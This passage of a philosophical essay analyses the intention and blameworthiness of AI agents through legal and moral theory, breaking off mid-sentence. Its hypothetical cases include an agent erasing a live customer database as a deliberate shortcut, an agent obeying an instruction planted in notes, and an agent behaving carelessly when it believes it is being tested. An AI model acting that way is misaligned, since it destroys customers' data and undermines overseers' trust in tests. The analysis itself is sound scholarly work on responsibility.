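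They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana first. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. They also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, and moved on to bananas. We would expect this if it intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to getting them to say "banana".

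Their last example is less convincing. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Since its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended to teach him. A more natural explanation is that naming the explosive led the model to recognise what it was translating. Ward and colleagues consider this explanation, and also that the new wording may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

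The example shows that, when we test language models this way, the sentence we add to guarantee an outcome may change other things too. The aspirin test has this problem as well, because mentioning an ambulance also tells the model that the user has taken sensible precautions. All of these tests were demonstrations on a few prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how closely a language model resembles the ideal agent in their proof.

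An engineer can run a cleaner test on an AI agent by changing the agent's situation instead of the wording. To test the shortcut, she could restore the system to its earlier state, empty a copy of the live database herself and restart the agent with the same request. If it then clears the test database without sending any command to the live one, that is good evidence that it originally erased the live database to remove the references. If it still sends the erase command, it had some other reason for erasing the database, or no reason.

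### The best and the worst an agent could have done

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that doesn't require guaranteeing anything. They use a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings to calculate how likely the agent was to bring about an outcome, and compare this with the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable agent could have achieved. They define two numbers:

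*Intention quotient* = (agent's chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

*Scope of agency* = highest chance − lowest chance

Suppose that the most careful driver would have had a 0.1 chance of hitting a certain pedestrian, the most murderous driver a 0.9 chance, and a self-driving car a 0.7 chance. The car's intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so it drove much more like someone trying to hit the pedestrian than like someone trying to avoid her. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the way the car was driven could make a large difference to the chance of a collision. If the scope is close to zero, no way of driving could have changed that chance much, and the quotient is not very informative.

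Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated collision on an icy road, where a parked truck hid the pedestrian from the car. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied conditions such as the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Averaged over 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which by their standards is evidence that the car meant to hit her. A second driving program scored about 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, which was inconclusive. A third scored 0.14, evidence that it had not meant to hit anyone. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba recommends using the measure to work out who is responsible after an autonomous system has caused harm.

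As with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the result depends on what we compare the agent with. In the hidden link, an agent that did nothing would have left the live database alone, while this agent was certain to empty it. The quotient and scope are then both 1, which looks like strong evidence of intention. But if we compare the agent only with agents that cleared the test database as the engineer asked, all of them would have emptied the live database too, so the scope is zero and we can conclude nothing. The narrower comparison is fairer, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues similarly excluded cars that stop for no reason.

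Even the narrower comparison gives the wrong result for the mix-up. Other agents would have cleared the right database and left the live one alone, so the quotient and the scope are both 1, although the agent was only confused about a name. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't take an agent's beliefs into account and so provides only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires a model of everything relevant in the agent's surroundings, which is easier to build for a pedestrian crossing than for a company's computer systems.

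### Agents that do not plan

Some programs learn without forming any picture of how the world works. A *model-free* learner takes actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. After training, it produces the action it has learned for each situation. This seems to rule out intention, since the program can't predict what its action will do.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, disagree. They compare these programs to people acting on habit, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 thinking. A commuter who takes her usual train without reflecting still takes it intentionally. They then apply a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, by which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if:

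1. she wants the result;
2. she believes that her act might bring it about;
3. she acts because of that belief.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a program wants what it receives rewards for. Training makes the program more likely to choose actions that led to the rewarded result, and this can stand in for both believing that an action works and acting on that belief. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Under Duff's test of failure, someone intends an effect if she would regard her act as a failure without it. Many learning programs estimate how much reward they will receive, so we could say that such a program has failed when it receives less than it estimated.

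CoinRun is a problem for the first step of this argument. The program that ran past the coin had been trained in a game whose goal was to collect it, so by Ashton and Franklin's standard it wanted the coin. Its behaviour suggests that it wanted to reach the end of the level. Ashton and Franklin do say that we can judge a model-free program's intentions only together with the surroundings in which it learned. But in those surroundings, getting the coin and reaching the end always went together, so someone had to move the coin to find out which one the program wanted.

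Courts have acquitted people who did something in their sleep, because they were not aware of what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin raise the possibility that the same is true of a program that only reacts, without settling it. They also concede that a model-free program can't explain why it did something, and that it would be hard to make it obey an instruction such as "do not lie". An AI agent built on a language model can write an explanation, but that explanation may not be true.

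### Written reasoning

In the mix-up, the agent might write in its reasoning, before the command, that the engineer wants the test database cleared and that crm-10 is the test copy. The command "Erase crm-10" could come from an agent that confused two names or from one that was taking the shortcut. If we can rely on the written reasoning, we can use it to tell under which description the agent was acting.

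Keshet thinks a model's written reasoning can't tell us why it issued a command. The model produces its reasoning in the same way as all its other text, one piece at a time according to learned probabilities. A model may write out several solutions and settle on the one that appears most often, but Keshet denies that it understands them as competing reasons. Even if he is right about understanding, the reasoning could still be evidence of what produced the command, just as a ship's log is evidence of why the ship turned.

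A better question is whether the reasoning affects the command. Chai and Railton report that models perform significantly better when they write out their steps, which is some evidence that reasoning affects what models do. But this is true on average, and a particular line of reasoning might still have no effect on the command. An agent could choose a command for one reason and write down another that its readers would like better.

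List's two conditions suggest how to check. The engineer can restore the agent to the point just after it wrote its reasoning and change the line "crm-10 is the test copy" to "crm-10 is the live database". If the agent no longer sends the command to erase crm-10, the original line made a difference. If it erases crm-10 whichever line it reads, it was not acting because it took crm-10 for the test copy. She can then keep the original line and change something unimportant, such as the time of day or the wording of the request. If the agent still sends the command, the link between the line and the command is fairly robust. She would need to repeat both experiments several times.

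It also matters when the agent wrote the explanation. A plan written before the command can guide it, much as Anscombe's shopper is guided by his list, and if the two don't match, the mistake is in the command. A report written after the erasure is more like the detective's record of what the shopper bought. It can't have caused the erasure, and the agent may have worked it out from the log, as the engineer would. Ashton and Franklin mention a theory that people developed the ability to explain themselves for a similar purpose, to make sense of what their own quick reactions had already done. If an agent writes only after the erasure that it mistook crm-10 for the test copy, the engineer still needs to rerun the task to find out whether that is why it sent the command.

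## From own action to blame

Davidson observed that saying someone did a thing tends to accuse her, while stating her intention tends to excuse or justify her. But stating her intention also concedes that she acted. If Brutus killed Caesar to remove a tyrant, then his wish to do so caused his action, and his action caused Caesar's death. His defenders will stress the wish and his accusers the death, but both accept that he killed Caesar.

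Similarly, an engineer who knows that an AI agent erased the live database doesn't yet know whether to blame it. In the shortcut, the mix-up, the hidden link and the double repair, the agent erased the same records, but few people would blame it equally for all four. The cases differ in what the agent was aiming at, and in what it knew or could have found out. (All of this assumes that an AI agent can have aims and beliefs.)

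### Levels of fault

Criminal lawyers have a ready-made scale for such differences. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a pattern for the criminal law of American states, and it influenced thirty-four new state codes. It has four levels of fault for causing a result:

- A person causes it *purposely* if causing it is her conscious object.
- She causes it *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it.
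- She causes it *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it.
- She causes it *negligently* if she is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it.

For the last two levels, her conduct must also fall grossly short of what we could expect from a law-abiding or reasonable person in her situation. All the levels require that she acted voluntarily or failed to do something she had a duty to do. A convulsion is not voluntary, but a habitual movement can be. If a driver turned towards his old house out of habit and hit a cyclist, he could not call the turn involuntary.

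The Institute wrote the Code for people and corporations, but its levels fit the database cases well. In the shortcut, the agent erased the live database purposely, as a means of removing the references. If an agent reads a warning about the hidden link and clears the test database anyway, it erases the live one knowingly. In the double repair, the erasure was far from certain to arrive first, so the agent was reckless. In the mix-up, the agent was negligent if it should have noticed that crm-10 might be the live database. In the hidden link without a warning, the agent was not at fault.

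The second level also helps with a problem about intention. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's proposed definition, the agent in the shortcut may intend to empty the database without intending the customers to lose their records. This would be a poor defence under the Code, because the agent was practically certain they would lose them. If a law doesn't specify a level of fault, even recklessness is enough.

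Negligence is harder to apply to AI agents, because we have to decide whom to compare them with. If we compare an agent with other AI agents, a mistake they all make will never count as negligent. If we compare it with a careful engineer, we may blame it for lacking abilities that nobody gave it. A fairer standard is what a careful agent with the same tools and information would have noticed.

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, draws the line between recklessness and negligence differently. He holds that recklessness is practical indifference to other people's interests, which someone can show by knowingly taking a risk, by failing to notice one, or by unreasonably believing there is none. On his view, an agent that never considered the customers might be reckless even though it foresaw no risk to them. But indifference would be hard to prove from an agent's written reasoning.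 If the reasoning doesn't mention the customers, the agent may have been indifferent to them, or it may have had no reason to think they were involved.

### Mistake as an excuse

In many excuses, a person admits to acting intentionally under one description of what they did but denies it under the description that attracts blame. Duff gives the example of a visitor who rings a doorbell and wakes a baby. She rang the bell intentionally, but there was nothing wrong with that, and she didn't know the baby was asleep. The agent in the mix-up has the same kind of excuse.

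Some mistakes of this form excuse nothing. Hamlet didn't know that he was killing Polonius, but he meant to kill the man behind the arras. Under the Code, someone who sets out to harm one person or damage one piece of property is not excused because he hit another. If he would have been guilty of a lesser crime had his belief been true, the mistake reduces his guilt to that level but no further. The mix-up is a better excuse because the agent would have done exactly what the engineer asked if crm-10 had been the test copy. An agent that set out to destroy one company's records and destroyed another's by mistake would not have that excuse.

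How much a mistake excuses also depends on the level of fault. If the agent sincerely believed that crm-10 was the test copy, it did not erase the live database purposely or knowingly, however foolish the belief was. Nor was it reckless, unless it was aware of a serious risk that it was wrong. But it may still have been negligent, unless its belief was reasonable. The *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one that the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. The summary of *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton* likewise interprets the Code to mean that a mistake needs to be reasonable only if the law requires no more than negligence.

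The American Law Institute gives the example of a man who deliberately kills someone because he believes he must to save his own life. If his belief is false and he was negligent in holding it, the Institute treats him as a negligent killer. His mistake reduces his guilt but doesn't remove it. Similarly, an agent that sends an erase command without reading a clear label is less at fault than one that takes the shortcut, but it is still at fault.

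The unreasonableness of a belief can also be a reason to doubt that the person held it. The *Commonwealth Criminal Code*, a guide for lawyers from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, includes a rule that lets a court consider how reasonable a mistake was when deciding whether the defendant made it. If every list the agent read described crm-10 as the live database, the engineer would have good reason to doubt a later report from the agent that it had mistaken crm-10 for the test copy.

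Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the agent could easily have found out the truth. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, imagine a self-driving car that turns a corner and hits a pedestrian who was hidden by a building. The car's ignorance may excuse it, but it might still be responsible if it could have learned about the pedestrian from another car at the junction or a camera on the building. Likewise, the agent in the mix-up might have needed only one query to learn that crm-10 held real customers' records.

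It is worse to avoid finding out. A draft rule in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 3* would treat a person as knowing a fact if she was reckless about it and avoided checking it in order to escape criminal liability. An AI agent has little reason to fear prosecution, but it might leave a file unread because a warning in it would oblige the agent to stop. If we saw this in its reasoning, we would have good grounds to treat the agent as having read the warning.

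### Beckers's definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, turns some of these ideas into a definition of responsibility that a program could apply. He regards responsibility for an outcome as weaker than blame. Anyone who is to blame for an outcome is also responsible for it, but someone can be responsible for an outcome that is harmless or even good.

On this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, it had control over its action, which Beckers assumes of any AI system whose program is working correctly. Second, the action caused the outcome. Third, the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. In the case of the fault, the agent fails the first condition because the stray command came from a bug.

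The causal condition starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect. Suppose two assassins shoot a man, and both bullets pierce his heart at the same moment. Either shot was enough to kill him, so each assassin caused his death, although neither could have prevented it. Suppose instead that the first bullet arrives slightly earlier, and the man collapses before the second can hit him. The second assassin didn't cause the death, so he isn't responsible for it, although Beckers thinks what he did was still blameworthy.

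If the first assassin holds his fire, the second one's bullet kills the man. Holding fire helped allow that bullet to hit him, so on the simpler account it would be a cause of his death. Beckers avoids this absurd result by also requiring that some alternative would *not* have caused the outcome by the same route, or by part of it. The first assassin's only alternative was to shoot, which would also have caused the death by part of the same route, so holding his fire doesn't count as a cause.

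For the condition about belief, let P(a) be the chance that the agent gave to the outcome if it did *a*, and let C(a) be the chance it gave to *a*'s causing that outcome. An agent that did *a* meets the condition if there was an alternative *b* such that either:

1. P(a) > P(b), or
2. P(a) = P(b) and C(a) > C(b).

In other words, the agent could have made the outcome less likely, or could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The second clause covers a firing squad of ten, each of whom is certain that the others will shoot. None of them can improve the prisoner's chances, so under the first clause alone nobody would be responsible for his death. But each could have avoided being one of the killers by not shooting. Likewise, an AI agent could not escape responsibility for erasing a database on the grounds that another program was about to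 erase it anyway.

The first clause takes priority because an agent can reduce its chance of causing a harm while making the harm more likely. Beckers describes an assassin and a bomb with two switches. The assassin raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 by turning on his switch. Because of the wiring, this also lowers the chance that his choice will cause the explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. He is still plainly responsible if the bomb goes off.

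Any difference between P(a) and P(b), however small, satisfies the first clause. Beckers therefore adds a degree of responsibility, which depends mainly on the size of the difference. In the double repair case, the agent knew that the reset alone would have carried less risk to the live records, so it is responsible for their loss. In the hidden link case, the agent caused the loss but saw no risk of it, so it is not responsible.

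The mix-up shows a weakness in the definition. If the agent was certain that crm-10 was the test copy, it saw no risk to the live records, so it isn't responsible either. If it had even briefly suspected that it might be wrong, it would have been responsible. Because the definition uses the agent's own probabilities, an agent too careless to consider the risk escapes responsibility, while one that considers it and goes ahead does not. Beckers first describes the condition roughly as what the agent should have been able to foresee, and that version would avoid the problem.

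### The blameworthiness formula

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us choose whichever probabilities are most appropriate. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may honestly think a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In the doctor's case, they would use the probability he would have assigned to the patient's death if he had read the warnings.

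They measure blame by how much less likely the outcome would have been if the agent had done something else. They also consider what the agent would have had to sacrifice to do it. For example, we don't usually blame a man for failing to save a stranger if he could have done so only by giving up his own life, even though he could have lowered the stranger's chance of dying from 1 to 0.

Let p(a) be the chance of the outcome if the agent does *a*, and c(a) the cost of doing *a*. Let N be a number larger than the cost of any available act. The blameworthiness of doing *a* rather than *b* is then:

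B(a, b) = max(0, p(a) − p(b)) × (N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)) ÷ N

The first part is how much doing *b* would have lowered the chance of the outcome, or zero if it would not have. The second part is a discount for the extra cost of *b*. The overall blameworthiness of *a* is the highest value of B(a, b) across all alternatives *b*.

Suppose an AI agent could have checked which database was live before sending its erase command. The chance of losing the live records was 0.30 without the check and would have been 0.05 with it. If checking has no extra cost, the agent's blameworthiness relative to checking is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the extra cost is 1 unit and N is 10, blameworthiness is 0.25 × (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.225. If the check would have taken hours, at a cost of 8 units, blameworthiness falls to 0.25 × (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.05.

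An agent that checked and still lost the records would score zero relative to the agent that didn't check. This seems right, since skipping the check would only have made the loss more likely.

The agent usually has other alternatives, and the result can depend on which of them we include:

| Alternative to erasing without a check | Chance of loss | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, with N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
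| Check which database is live | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 |
| Wait for the engineer to confirm | 0.01 | 4 | 0.29 × 0.6 = 0.174 |
| Leave the task undone, at no cost | 0 | 0 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Leave the task undone, at a cost | 0 | 6 | 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

If leaving the task undone has no cost, the agent's overall blameworthiness is 0.30, and an agent that attempts any risky task is to blame for the whole risk. If failing to do the task has a cost of 6, overall blameworthiness falls to 0.225, and the relevant comparison is with the agent that checks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the decision about what counts as a cost partly to the modeler. Counting failure as a cost is more reasonable here, because the engineer wanted the database cleared.

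They measure costs by the agent's own preferences, which creates another problem. An agent that strongly disliked delay would assign a high cost to checking, and so would appear less blameworthy for not checking. Dastani and Yazdanpanah similarly ask whether a car's preferences should excuse it for hitting a pedestrian if its maker designed it to put its passengers' safety first. If we can replace a careless agent's probabilities with better ones, it seems we should also be able to replace its preferences.

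The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is. An agent that takes an extra 0.25 risk of deleting a spare file scores the same as one that takes that risk with every customer's records. Intention is left out too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that, by this measure, someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although he was trying to save the five. The number is therefore best used to compare agents that risked the same harm with the same aims.

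### Pat and Jill

The formula does not depend on whether the harm occurred. Suppose two copies of an AI agent skip the same check, and each takes the same 0.30 risk. One happens to erase the test database, and the other erases the live one. Both score 0.225, but the second copy's customers will probably be much angrier. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976 under the name *moral luck*.

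Duff illustrates it with Pat and Jill, who each shoot at someone, intending to kill him. Jill kills her victim, but Pat's moves at the last moment and the bullet misses. In English law, Jill is guilty of murder and receives a life sentence, while Pat is guilty of attempted murder and will probably receive a lighter one. The argument against treating them differently is as follows:

1. How much people are to blame should depend on what they choose and control, and not on chance.
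2. Pat and Jill made the same choice, and each did everything she could to kill.
3. Only chance made the difference between the two results.
4. So Pat and Jill are equally to blame and deserve the same sentence.

A parallel case about praise supports the first premise. Someone who does all he can to save a drowning child, and fails through no fault of his own, deserves as much credit as if he had succeeded. Duff also quotes a judge sentencing a man who had thrown a corrosive fluid at a girl without harming her. The judge called the lack of harm "something which in truth does not redound to your credit", but still reduced the sentence substantially.

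*Legal and Moral Problems in Criminal Attempts* accepts the argument and concludes that there is no rational basis for punishing attempts less severely than completed crimes. Duff's *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts* reports that the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, in *Attempts* (2010), also held that someone whose completed attempt fails deserves as much censure as if it had succeeded. The American Law Institute largely adopted this view in the Code, which generally treats an attempt as being as serious as the offence attempted, except for the gravest felonies.

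One reply is that results are evidence of how hard someone tried, since a person who misses may have been half-hearted. This is often true, but not of Pat, who tried as hard as Jill and was just as good a shot. Such evidence is also less needed with AI agents, because an engineer can often read the commands they sent.

Nagel's deeper worry was that chance affects people's choices as well as their results. Perhaps Pat would never have shot at anyone if her enemy had not moved to the same town. If we ignore everything that depends on chance, there may be nothing left to blame her for. But the two kinds of luck are not quite alike. Her enemy's arrival gave her an opportunity, but she still had to decide to shoot, whereas she had already made that decision when her victim got out of the way.

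A more promising reply separates how much someone is to blame from what she is to blame *for*. Jill is to blame for a death and Pat is not, because Pat killed nobody. This explains why we would say different things to them, but it doesn't justify different punishments, since they may still deserve equally severe blame. Duff points out that someone who causes an injury may also owe the victim compensation, while someone who only tried to cause one does not. We may react more strongly to Jill partly because she has more to repair.

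In his later book *Criminal Attempts*, Duff argued that criminal liability should depend partly on the actual effects of what people do. He wrote in a review of Yaffe that he had become unhappy with much of his own argument in that book.

We can accept the argument from luck about the two copies of the AI agent without denying that the customers have a claim. Both copies took the same risk for the same reasons, so an engineer deciding whether to give either one access to her databases again should treat them alike. But only one copy has left customers without their records.

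### When an attempt begins

If trying to do wrong is bad enough to deserve punishment, it matters when trying begins. On Yaffe's account, roughly, someone attempts a crime if she is committed to every element of it and that commitment guides what she does. Duff tests this with a man who decides to rob a shop but thinks he isn't fit enough. The man believes an advertisement claiming that a breakfast cereal will make him strong within a week, so he opens his wardrobe to get his shoes and go out to buy some. His commitment to the robbery guides him, so on Yaffe's account he is already trying to rob the shop.

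Yaffe thinks a court should not convict the man, because opening a wardrobe is very weak evidence of a robbery. Duff replies that the man is only preparing to rob, not yet trying to, and deserves less censure than he would if he were closer to completing the crime. Duff compares him to a painter who has made the first few brush strokes, or is still getting out the brushes, so that nobody can yet see the outline of a picture. Duff admits that this gives no sharp line between preparing and attempting.

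Yaffe's reason for not convicting the man might not apply to an AI agent. Suppose an agent writes that it will erase the live records tonight, and its first step is to list the company's databases. Its written plan is the kind of evidence that was missing in the wardrobe case. If we still think the agent hasn't yet tried to erase anything, we need something like Duff's distinction.

The law of attempts usually leaves out recklessness. In England, someone who recklessly wounds another person is guilty of wounding, but if her recklessness hurts nobody, she isn't guilty of *attempted* wounding. This fits the ordinary meaning of "attempt", since she wasn't trying to wound anyone. Duff still finds it puzzling that the law has a general offence for trying to cause harm and failing, but none for recklessly risking it. Similarly, the copy of the agent that skipped the check and got lucky attempted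 nothing wrong, but it was still at fault for the risk.

### Two mistakes about being tested

Engineers often test AI agents in simulated environments, and an agent may be wrong about whether it is in one. Suppose an engineer builds a replica of the company's systems, filled with invented customers, and asks an agent to clear the test database. The agent mistakes the replica for the real systems, decides to take the shortcut, and erases what it believes is the live database, but no customer loses anything.

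In another case, the engineer tells an agent that it is working in a replica and may try anything, but somebody has connected the agent to the real systems by mistake. The agent erases the live database to see whether the shortcut works, and the customers lose their records.

The first agent did no harm, but it was willing to destroy people's records to save itself some work. The second did great harm while believing that there was nobody to hurt. We would blame only the second if blame followed outcomes, but the argument from luck suggests that blame follows fault, in which case we should blame the first more.

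The first agent's act resembles what lawyers call an *impossible attempt*. Duff describes a woman who buys a video recorder that she wrongly believes is stolen, and a man who tries to make cocaine from a powder that could never have produced any. Both are guilty of attempts under English law, which judges them by the facts as they believed them to be. The *Model Penal Code* has the same rule. Duff has more sympathy with the opposing view, that someone so far from committing the crime has not really begun it.

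The woman's case is stranger than the man's. He failed to get what he wanted, while she got her recorder, and its being stolen was not part of her plan. An agent that erased a replica in order to hurt the customers would resemble the man, since its plan failed. The agent that took the shortcut is more like the woman, because it wanted to remove the references and succeeded. It is a little odd to say that this agent attempted to destroy the customers' records, but it went ahead when it was practically certain that it would destroy them.

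The second agent made a mistake of fact, so it did not destroy real records purposely or knowingly. Whether it was reckless or negligent depends on the evidence it had. The engineer's word was a good reason to believe the systems were a replica. But if new orders kept arriving from customers with working addresses and the agent paid no attention to them, it could still have been reckless or negligent.

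Suppose the agent could have stopped to ask the engineer, with no downside and no risk to the records. Under the blameworthiness formula, the second agent scores 0.02 by its own beliefs if it thought there was only a 0.02 chance that the systems were real, but 0.60 by the evidence if the orders made the true chance about 0.60. The first agent scores 0.95 by its own beliefs if it was 0.95 sure that it was erasing real records, although it erased none. Beckers's definition ranks the two agents the opposite way because it covers only outcomes that occurred. The first agent caused no loss of real records, so it is not responsible for any, whereas the second is responsible to some small degree.

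An agent that behaves carelessly whenever it believes it is in a test also takes a risk that can't be seen in any single case. If it mistakes one in every 200 real jobs for a test, it will make about 50 such mistakes in 10,000 real jobs. Each might look excusable by itself, but an agent that knows it can be wrong in this way has a reason to check before doing anything that would be disastrous outside a test, particularly if checking is easy.

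## Dividing responsibility between the AI agent and people

In a footnote to "Agency", Davidson imagines that Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and that Smith also acts intentionally. Nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but we might or might not say that Jones killed him. The case is awkward for Davidson, who held that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Jones's action caused Smith to shoot, and the shot caused Clifford's death, so Jones seems to have caused the death.

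We could accept this and say that both men caused Clifford's death. Davidson thought that to say only Smith did, we would have to deny that causation is always *transitive* (that whatever causes a cause of an event also causes the event). The accordion effect would then extend from Smith's finger to Clifford's death, but not back through Smith to Jones.

An engineer who asks an AI agent to clear a test database sets it to work, somewhat as Jones did with Smith, although she doesn't want anyone harmed. If the agent erases the live database, we have to decide whether she is still responsible for anything, given that the erasure was the agent's action.

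### When somebody else steps in

Davidson referred his readers to *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain. If a man drops a lit cigarette into some bracken and a breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying out when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

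The rule has exceptions. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked may have to pay for what a thief takes, even though the thief acted freely. The client relied on him to lock the door, and the point of locking it was to keep thieves out.

An AI agent's act could break the chain only if it met the same conditions. In the mix-up and the hidden link, the agent did not know that it was erasing live records, so its act was not informed. A human assistant who made the same mistake would not have broken the chain either. In the fault, the agent did nothing that could break it. Only in the shortcut might the agent's act have broken the chain, because there the agent knew what it was erasing and chose to erase it, if AI agents can know and choose things at all.

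Even in the shortcut case, the agent is not much like the stranger with the petrol. The stranger had no connection with the man who dropped the cigarette, whereas the agent was doing a job for the engineer, with access that she or her company had given it. The stranger can also be held to account for the petrol. If we let the agent's choice break the chain but can't hold the agent to account, nobody will answer to the customers.

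In the case of the planted instruction, a person also intervened when a stranger hid a line in the notes. His act was free, deliberate and informed, and it came between the engineer's request and the loss. It may therefore excuse her, unless she was supposed to guard against such tricks, as the decorator was supposed to guard against thieves. The agent's compliance does not excuse the stranger in the same way, because the agent mistook his line for part of its orders and so did not know whom it was obeying.

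### The responsibility gap

It can look as though people escape responsibility whatever we decide about the agent:

1. Either the erasure was the agent's own action or it was not.
2. If it was, the agent's choice came between the people involved and the loss, so they are excused.
3. If it was not, the erasure was a malfunction that those people neither intended nor foresaw, so they are excused.
4. So they are excused either way.

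The third step is easier to reject. If a driver never has his brakes checked and they fail, he is to blame for the crash even though he didn't intend or foresee it, because he should have foreseen it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a more careful version of the worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that learn, so that their behaviour no longer follows rules that a programmer wrote. His argument is roughly this:

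1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict and control everything it does.
3. So for some of what such a machine does, neither its makers nor its users are responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So for some of what it does, nobody is responsible.

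Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that our traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The second premise is true of AI agents, since nobody can list in advance everything that a language model with tools might do. The first premise is true only if "well enough" does not mean predicting the particular act. A woman who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but she can predict that it may bite one. Similarly, an engineer who gives an AI agent permission to erase live records may not predict that it will take the shortcut, but she can foresee that it might erase the records. She could have given it access only to the test database, or made a backup first. If she knows that the agent is unpredictable, she has a reason to take more care.

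This reply leaves a small gap. In the hidden link case, the engineer may have taken every reasonable precaution and still had no way to learn of the link. Perhaps the person who set it up years ago should have left a note, but if he did and a flood destroyed it, there may be nobody to blame. The same would be true if the engineer had asked a human assistant to clear the test database, so this gap has little to do with AI.

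Someone could also deny the fourth premise and hold the agent itself responsible. Popa would object that the agent's goals come from people. Even without that objection, the customers would gain little from holding the agent responsible, because it has no money to compensate them and it is unclear what would count as punishing it.

### Responsibility for what another agent does

The second step of the dilemma assumes that one agent's free choice removes responsibility from everyone who acted earlier. In *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, Blomberg argues against this by comparing two ways of bringing about a murder.

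In the first story, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing the shot has a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of a robber called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he knows there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will then kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

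Blomberg's argument, in outline, is:

1. In both stories, Stringer is responsible for a movement under his direct control. He moves his finger in one and his tongue and lips in the other.
2. In both, he makes the movement in order to bring about Mouzone's killing, and it brings the killing about in the way he foresaw.
3. This is enough to make him responsible for the killing when he fires the gun himself.
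4. So it is also enough when Omar fires it.

Omar is fully to blame too, though Blomberg does not mean that he is solely to blame. Two people can each deserve as much blame for a killing as either would have deserved alone, so blaming Omar does not reduce Stringer's blame. The dilemma is tempting partly because we imagine blame as a fixed amount to share out.

The argument does not require us to say that Stringer killed Mouzone or that Jones shot Clifford. Some philosophers would say that Stringer is responsible only for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, not for Omar's act of killing him. Blomberg mentions that Johannes Himmelreich has defended a view of this kind in work on killer robots, but sees no moral significance in the difference.

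Anglo-American criminal law gives more weight to Omar's part in the death. Under the *autonomy doctrine*, his free and intentional act breaks the connection between Stringer and the death, and Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable. Blomberg accepts that there may be good policy reasons for this rule, but he does not think it is a good guide to blame.

His argument fits the planted instruction well. The stranger wanted the live database erased and wrote a line he expected an AI agent to follow. He is fully to blame for the erasure whether the agent's compliance was its own action or only a mechanical process, just as Stringer is to blame whether he uses Omar or a gun.

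That view does not fit the engineer in the shortcut case, because she never intended the live database to be emptied. She would also not be responsible for the shortcut on a stricter view that Blomberg attributes to David Atenasio, which requires the first person to have authorised the second to act on her behalf. She authorised the agent to clear only the test database. Blomberg does think it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing deserve partial blame for it. If so, the engineer's responsibility depends on what she did before the agent started, such as the access she gave it and the warnings she ignored.

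### How people divide causation and blame

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a loss. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five studies in which María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested how people make that judgment when an AI is involved. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

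In the first study, with 50 participants, the user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On average, participants gave the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. For blame, they gave the AI 78 and the user 45.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied who chose what:

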